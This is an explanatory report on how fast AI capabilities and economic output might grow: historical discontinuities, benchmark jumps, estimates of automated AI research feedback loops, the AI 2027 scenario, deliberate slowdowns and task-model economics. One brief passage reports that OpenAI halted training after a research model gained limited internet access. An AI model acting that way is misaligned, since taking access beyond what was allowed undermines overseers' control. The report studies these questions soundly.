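AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 63 events that put progress at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Only ten put progress more than a century ahead of a trend clear enough to make the jump convincing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, counting two telegraph cables as separate events.

| Event | What changed |
|---|---|
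| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure rose from about 13 metres to 62.5 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Short messages took hours or less, instead of over a week by ship |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shells reached 25 miles up, against about one mile before |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as the fastest liner |
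| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Nearly doubled the longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, against about twice before |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, against about 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, against roughly 30 a year earlier |

The transatlantic flight is the best analogy for a missing skill. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes kept getting faster for 16 years before they could fly that far, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by all of that improvement at once. Grace points out that people who tracked rockets could have predicted the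 similar jump that missiles caused. Forecasters might get some warning of a jump in AI by tracking separate skills, even when AI can't yet do the whole job.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to have them, so this is a rough upper limit on how common they are. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This somewhat supports Christiano's view, because owners rarely care most about a ship's size. Two of the trends involved AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and that trend had just two years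 of earlier data.

Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The results depend on what counts as the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating towards a singularity. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate would see fewer discontinuities than one who expects steady growth. A ten-year cut-off is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in computer security is far below it. A sudden gain of two years' progress would be too, but it could still catch governments unprepared.

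The survey therefore suggests that, absent other evidence, a huge jump in AI is unlikely, but it can't rule one out. AI Impacts separately reviewed the arguments that AGI is more prone to jumps than other technologies and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### What does a sudden benchmark gain prove?

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, is a set of simple games with no instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal, and they score higher for winning in fewer moves. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored under 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2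 Astra reached 70.3% on that setup in November.

This is very fast progress, but AI Impacts' method couldn't classify it as a discontinuity, because a new test has no earlier trend to compare it with. Designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have room to rise. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

Scores can also jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of such tasks. At 98% per step, it will complete 67%. In ARC-AGI-3, later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones, so small errors can add up in a similar way.

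A big gain can also come from the software around a model rather than the model itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard setup and medium reasoning effort, but 99.9% when ARC Prize let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. This resembles the missing-skill argument, since better memory made the model's other abilities far more effective.

Practice on similar puzzles could also explain a jump. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the number code for colours from earlier ARC puzzles without being told it, which suggests that its training data included those puzzles. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels and wrote compact rules for unfamiliar games, which looks more like real learning.

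Several teams have made this kind of progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the open ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. In the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and four teams passed 85%. Hanson would expect this pattern, in which competitors reach similar results at about the same time.

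Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called GPT-6 Astra's ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests such work better than ARC does. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

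So Marcus was largely right about the gap between AI's performance on puzzles and on paid work, though that gap is closing quickly. The rise on the Remote Labor Index doesn't prove that the underlying skills jumped, because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough. But clients pay for finished work, so a sudden rise in completed projects matters to them even if the skills improved gradually.

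### Models that only companies can use

Outsiders can see only what companies release or choose to reveal. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, though the models did not yet surpass people in virtually every field. In one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

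Delays between building and releasing models can make publicly available capability jump only if the delays grow and then shrink. If companies released nothing for 18 months while their internal models improved steadily, and then released the latest one, the public would see 18 months of progress at once. If companies instead released every model six months late, the public would see progress at the same rate as inside the companies, but six months behind.

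Competition makes this less likely, because a company that holds back its models loses customers to rivals that don't. But according to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow its releases. Companies could also offer products built on a powerful model without releasing the model itself, which would give outsiders some idea of what it can do.

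Anthropic has withheld a model stronger than Mythos 5 from the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, although it improves on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos improved on Opus 4.6. A model can therefore speed up AI research inside the company even if the public never gets access to it.

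Christiano usually expects gradual progress, but he thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for a long time, for example because of a ban, and then started using it. All the capability that had built up in the meantime would start contributing at once.

People inside AI companies could also miss a jump. In its risk report on Model 2, Anthropic says that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and that it is less confident in its assessment than it was in earlier reports.

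## Is the feedback loop strong enough yet, and how fast might it run?

AI companies publish few of the figures needed to calculate how strong the software feedback loop is, so two papers from autumn 2026 estimated its strength from public data. The loop led to an explosion in about half of Tadepalli's simulations. A team led by Tom Cunningham of METR concluded that the loop is still too weak to cause one but is getting stronger.

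### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's account, the feedback loop is strong enough only if AI improves fast enough in both capability (the share of AI research tasks it can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of computation). Gains in capability alone wouldn't be enough, because a company would have the same number of AI researchers as before, spread more thinly over more tasks.

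He measures each kind of improvement as a return on research, and the threshold is one, as it is for the ratio λ/β. For efficiency, a return above one means that doubling the total research ever done more than doubles efficiency.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given result has fallen, and found that efficiency improved about 2.5 times a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, grew about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07. Doubling research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to break even.

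Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from how long people spend on METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the working hours that still need a human. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra computing power. This gives a return of 3.45, well above one. But the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Starting from one-hour tasks would have given a return of about 1.4.

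Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different inputs, and both returns were above one in 49% of the runs. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the inputs simply span the published estimates. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either return could be below one.

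Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the runs, and its rate of improvement matters more to the outcome than all the other inputs together. The runs combine four estimates of that rate, which range from 9% a year to more than threefold. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How much does each gain in AI speed up research?

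In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether a company's AI is already good enough at research to keep progress accelerating if the company stopped adding staff and chips today. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

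Their calculation traces one pass through the loop. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. In a 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

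Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only 4%. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and another estimate they cite is tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%.

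The 9% is also an average, and recent points have probably raised productivity more than early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the last four raised it by 19%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why both estimates can be reasonable

The papers use similar figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's return on efficiency research is 1.07, and Cunningham and colleagues use 1. The papers differ mainly in timing. Tadepalli studies where the loop leads as AI takes over a growing share of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues study its effect now, when people still contribute a lot.

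Doubling AI's contribution to a company's research raises the total research effort by 10% if AI supplies a tenth of it, and by 90% if AI supplies nine tenths. The feedback from better AI can therefore start weak and become strong as AI's share grows, even if research gets no easier. A loop could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions in the long run and still fail Cunningham's test in 2026.

Neither estimate settles what happens after full automation. Tadepalli's 49% could be too high because he leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It could also be too low, because he assumes that some tasks always need people and counts AI that chooses experiments better than any human only as a gain in efficiency. Because returns are so close to one, a modest error in either direction would change the answer.

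### What can AI researchers do now?

METR's time horizon is the longest-running direct measure. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If it keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach about seven months of full-time work by mid-2028. If it instead doubles every 196 days, the average pace since 2019, it will reach about six or seven weeks by then.

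METR is running short of tasks long enough to check this. It has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but it has timed people successfully completing only five of them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

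Besides the ability to complete long tasks, research requires *research taste*, the judgement to choose good problems and experiments and to draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of this that involves experiments. Each model designed its own experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, using the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each of eight tasks. The study compared the models with the best human attempt.

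Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. A model can reach an expert's score quickly and then get little further. Saving computing time would help the loop if experiments are the bottleneck, but superintelligence also requires results that experts couldn't get at all. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

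TasteVal supplies the problem and a clear score to maximise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Other tests that leave more to the AI have also produced weaker results:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars.
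- *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues from July 2026. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the paper's authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would score 50%.

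These tests are small, since Owen and Bye used one human method for comparison and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. Agreement with other researchers also doesn't prove that a proposal is good. Still, the tests suggest that AI is much better at improving a known measure than at deciding what to try when no measure exists. Research companies need both abilities. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

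Even on well-defined problems, AI can run out of improvements to find. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to make a small language model train faster. They found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If this is typical, a company can't make huge progress just by running a huge number of AI researchers.

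### Reports from inside the companies

AI companies report larger effects on their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the company's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Chan and colleagues, citing the same report, say that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a later Anthropic study, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

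These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if they spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

Favaro and Clark also compared decisions by human researchers and by Claude. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, explains that the test used moments when the human had gone in the wrong direction, and that the judge was another copy of Claude that could see the outcome. A model could therefore win most of these comparisons and still make worse decisions than people ordinarily do.

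A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

This is close to the measurement that Cunningham and colleagues want. By their threshold, a 1.8-fold gain in research effort would be enough if the two models were less than about four index points apart. But METR's pilot covered a single, easily measured task, and people's work is only one input to research. If a company's supply of chips for experiments stays the same, total research effort rises less than 1.8-fold.

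### How fast could the loop run?

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all the research and the returns stayed favourable, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

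The 76% comes from averages across three fields of AI research, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, it would take about ten years and require more improvement than their highest ceiling on software efficiency allows.

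Those times all assume that progress starts at today's pace. If replacing human researchers with faster AI copies gave an immediate boost, as Davidson and Houlden expect, progress would be quicker from the start. But Chan and colleagues point out that past software gains came while companies were rapidly adding chips. Some of those gains may have needed the extra chips, in which case the old data overstate how strong the loop would be without added chips.

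An acceleration could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe *growth spurts*, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until something else limits progress. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. Progress would then slow again unless AI could also improve the other parts.

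### AI 2027 as a worked example

The best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. To forecast the takeoff, they estimated how long people would need for each step without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the research.

| Milestone | Date in scenario | Speed of AI research, compared with humans alone | Time to next milestone with humans alone |
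|---|---|---|---|
| AI that outdoes the best human programmers | March 2027 | 5 times | About 4 years |
| AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 times | About 19 years |
| AI far better at AI research than any human | November 2027 | 250 times | About 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

People would need about 19 years to complete the step from August to November, for example, but AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast by the end. At an average of about 80 times, the work takes three months.

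The later figures are guesses about machines that nobody has built. No experiment can show whether people would need 95 years for the last step, rather than 20 or 1,000. In the scenario, that step takes about a month, which is less than one large training run takes today, so companies would have to find much faster ways to turn new ideas into better models.

When it was published, *AI 2027* already described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were roughly on track. In his first update of 2026,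 Kokotajlo then moved his forecast for automated coding earlier by about a year and a half.

TasteVal's results could bring forecast dates for superintelligence forward again. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes research taste improves as fast in real AI research as on their eight small tasks.

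The scenario's central prediction can't be checked yet, because its takeoff begins in March 2027, three months from now, with AI that can do everything the best programmers do. So far, the scenario has been more accurate about the direction of change than about dates. Unsupervised work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which shows how quickly the situation can change, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete.

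### What if companies slow down on purpose?

All these calculations assume that companies go as fast as they can, but OpenAI twice chose to go slower in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

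An eleven-day pause hardly matters to a forecast measured in years, but if a year's worth of progress took five weeks, the pause would delay nearly four months' worth.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If companies had to wait that long at each of the three steps in *AI 2027*, the takeoff would last 15 to 18 months instead of nine. That is still fast, but the last step would take three or four months instead of one, giving evaluators time to test a model before it changed anything else.

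A compulsory wait sets a minimum time for each generation of models, so companies could complete at most four to six generations a year. It doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how far capabilities can rise in a given period, which would control the pace more directly but would require a reliable way to measure capability.

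To prevent an explosion, Tadepalli would target efficiency gains, since his model can't produce one without them. Cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate, but it would take a 60% cut at the top of his 95% interval, and a regulator wouldn't know in advance which figure was right. Efficiency gains are also harder for outsiders to see than new data centres, because a company can make them by changing its code.

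Public opposition might slow AI without any such plan. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for experiments and training, but companies could still improve the software they run on their existing chips. A company that pauses voluntarily also gives its rivals time to catch up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to check that everyone complies with a slowdown before they need to agree on one.

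## Why might output grow far more slowly than capability?

AI research could speed up without making the economy grow faster. Even if AI made a year's progress in five weeks, a nurse would need just as long to dress a wound, and concrete would still take weeks to reach full strength. Economists who expect slow growth mostly accept that AI will become very capable, but they argue that the work it can't do will hold back total output.

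### An economy made of tasks

Economists' main tool for this question is the *task model*, in which everything the economy produces depends on many different tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Charles Jones, who devised the standard equation for research, returned to the task model in an essay on AI. His example is a smartphone, which someone has to design, build from precisely made parts, ship, advertise and sell. If one of these steps fails, the others lose most of their value.

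Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each. Total output *Y* depends on the output of every task, *Yᵢ*:

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average and the scarce tasks determine the result. These *weak links* stay slow or expensive and limit output however productive the other tasks become.

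Now suppose AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited. This raises output in two ways. The workers who used to do those tasks can move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as many workers. People can also use more of the free tasks to make up for the scarce ones, which multiplies output by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Multiplying the two gives the most that output per worker can rise:

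(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI takes over half the tasks, twice as many people can do the remaining work, which doubles output. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited AI work on the automated tasks can at most double output again, to four times the original level. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, so the extra AI work adds almost nothing and output only about doubles.

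| Share of tasks made free | σ | Ceiling on output | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 times | 32% | 4.7% |
| 50% | near 0 | 2 times | 15% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 times | 151% | 17% |
| 90% | near 0 | 10 times | 58% | 8% |

These rates are in addition to ordinary growth, and they stop once the economy reaches the ceiling. The same automation can therefore produce explosive growth or a few decades of good growth, depending on how long it takes. The last tasks to be automated also raise the ceiling most. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of the work raises it fourfold, and automating most of the rest raises it another 25-fold.

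All of this assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If they can't, the fourfold ceiling falls to twofold, and with σ near zero there is no gain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The task model gives the same result if σ is 0.2 and nobody changes jobs. If all the displaced workers could change jobs, GDP would rise by 138% at the same σ.

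### A hundred million times the computing power

The history of computing is the best-known evidence for weak links. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but economists haven't become 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

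Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, aircraft, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without lastingly changing the rate. One explanation is that each technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, so growth would have slowed without the next one. AI might be extremely valuable in the same way, by preventing a slowdown while growth stays at about 2%.

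When σ is below one, a task also becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. At σ = 0.5, if the price of one task falls a hundredfold, people do ten times as much of it, so their spending on it falls to a tenth relative to spending on other tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. In a talk summarised by Balsinde (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti calculated that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by about 2%.

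This is a fair warning to anyone who works in software and expects the whole economy to change as fast as their own job. But it covers only what people use software for now. If cheap software could also run warehouses and design drugs, its benefits would spread far beyond that 2%. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automated nearly all the weak links. Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay was in proofs, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since the end of June 2026.

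### What did past automation contribute?

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a task model fitted to American data since 1950 to estimate how quickly automation has raised output. In the model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machines improve.

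One study found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performed. Over 30 years, a three-point gap multiplies a machine's productivity relative to a worker's by about 2.4. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, because improving machines at the same tasks soon adds little output when other tasks remain weak links that limit the total.

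Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project future growth. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If automation continues as it has across the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income reaches a singularity around 2060. In this model, weak links therefore delay explosive growth but don't prevent it.

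The historical figures are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that the numbers in their draft may change. The choice of which history to use matters more, though. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in the computer-industry scenario, and expects at least 30% by then because automation could happen sooner. Both figures are far above anything a rich country has sustained, so the disagreement about the fastest case is over how much growth would accelerate.

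### Lags, investment and buyers

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. To show why this is already a lot, they recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. People would become twice as rich with growth of 4.7% a year and ten times as rich with 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today.

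Moll and Imas agree that growth could explode in theory if machines can replace workers, since extra machines would no longer need extra people to run them. They argue that double-digit growth would require five things in practice:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
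- AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy too much of the gain.
- Automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

Output depends on adoption as well as capability. Electricity was slow to raise output because, as Jones explains, owners first had to reorganise or even move factories built around a central steam engine. If AI became able to do half of all tasks within a year but firms took 30 years to hand them over, the task model would still give growth of 4.7%. In a fast takeoff, adoption could therefore matter more for growth than the speed of the takeoff. AI might shorten the delay by planning the reorganisation or running new firms that have nothing to reorganise, though it couldn't by itself change a licensing law or persuade customers to trust a machine.

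Instead of buying more of what AI makes cheaply, people might spend the savings on land, live performances or care from another person. Spending that moves to things AI can't produce makes the weak links a larger part of the economy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) criticises economic studies of AI for almost always focusing on how much it could raise productivity, and rarely on what people would want the extra output for.

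Rapid growth would also need huge investment. If an economy's buildings, machines and chips are worth three years of its output, keeping that ratio while output grows by 4.7% a year requires new capital worth 14% of a year's output. At 15% growth it requires 45%, and at 32%, which would quadruple output in five years, it requires 96%, leaving almost nothing for people to consume. AI could reduce the investment needed by getting more from existing equipment, and foreign lenders could pay for some of it. But the fourfold rise would be very hard to finance if the remaining tasks needed as much capital as they do now.

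Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, predicts 23% growth in 2027 by default. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this extremely unlikely. Epoch AI therefore added optional assumptions that slow growth. Developers may invest less because others get some of the benefits of their research, investors may doubt that full automation is possible, and workers may be slow to change jobs.

The current AI investment boom has had a modest effect on output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the associated rise in share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6%. Extra demand in an economy near full employment also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as house building. Furman's simulation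 leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks have begun but are still small and debatable.

The five assumptions are not fully independent. AI that could automate work across the whole economy would probably also automate a lot of research, so the first assumption makes the fifth more likely. The fifth may also not be essential, because replacing workers with machines can speed up growth on its own. So even if each assumption has a low probability, that doesn't justify multiplying all five probabilities together.

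Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a crash wouldn't be enough. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

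### Would GDP show it?

Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. GDP values goods mainly at what people pay for them, so a free medical answer that saves a trip to the doctor can make someone better off while lowering measured output. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP figures can also overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting enormous spending on equipment, and understate the productivity gains that spread from it. Companies often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, although the model, like a machine, goes on producing value.

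Import AI describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada in which the American "AI economy" grows by 2,000% a year but barely shows up in the national statistics. Better statistics might reveal some of that growth, but in the task model, one activity can grow rapidly while GDP really does grow slowly. If a task accounts for 1% of spending and its output becomes unlimited, total output rises by only about 1% at σ = 0.5 when nobody changes jobs.

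### How automated research could make growth explode

The opposing case starts with research, where a small amount of automation can have repeated effects. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software and chips, which supply more AI workers for research. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the increase goes to more computing power.

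Diminishing returns weaken both loops. Davidson and colleagues estimate β, the measure of diminishing returns in the standard research equation, at about 1 for AI software, 0.2 for computer hardware and 3.1 for technology in the economy as a whole. If λ is 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency and makes hardware 32 times as good, but raises general technology by only about 25%. Ideas have been much easier to find in computer hardware than in most other fields.

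Growth explodes if an extra AI worker eventually leads to more than one further AI worker. In a simplified version of the condition, this happens when

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_A/(β_A × ℓ) > 1

Here *f* is the share of tasks AI has automated. The subscripts S, H and A refer to research on software, hardware and general technology, and Y to the production of goods and services. The labour share ℓ, the part of national income paid to workers, is about 0.6.

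Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough. To check this with the simplified condition, we can suppose that the number of AI workers rises by 1%.

| What changes | Eventual rise |
|---|---|
| Effective labour in each sector | 0.13% |
| Software efficiency | 0.13% |
| Hardware efficiency | 0.65% |
| Output, and so spending on computing | 0.20% |
| AI workers, from the last three combined | 0.98% |

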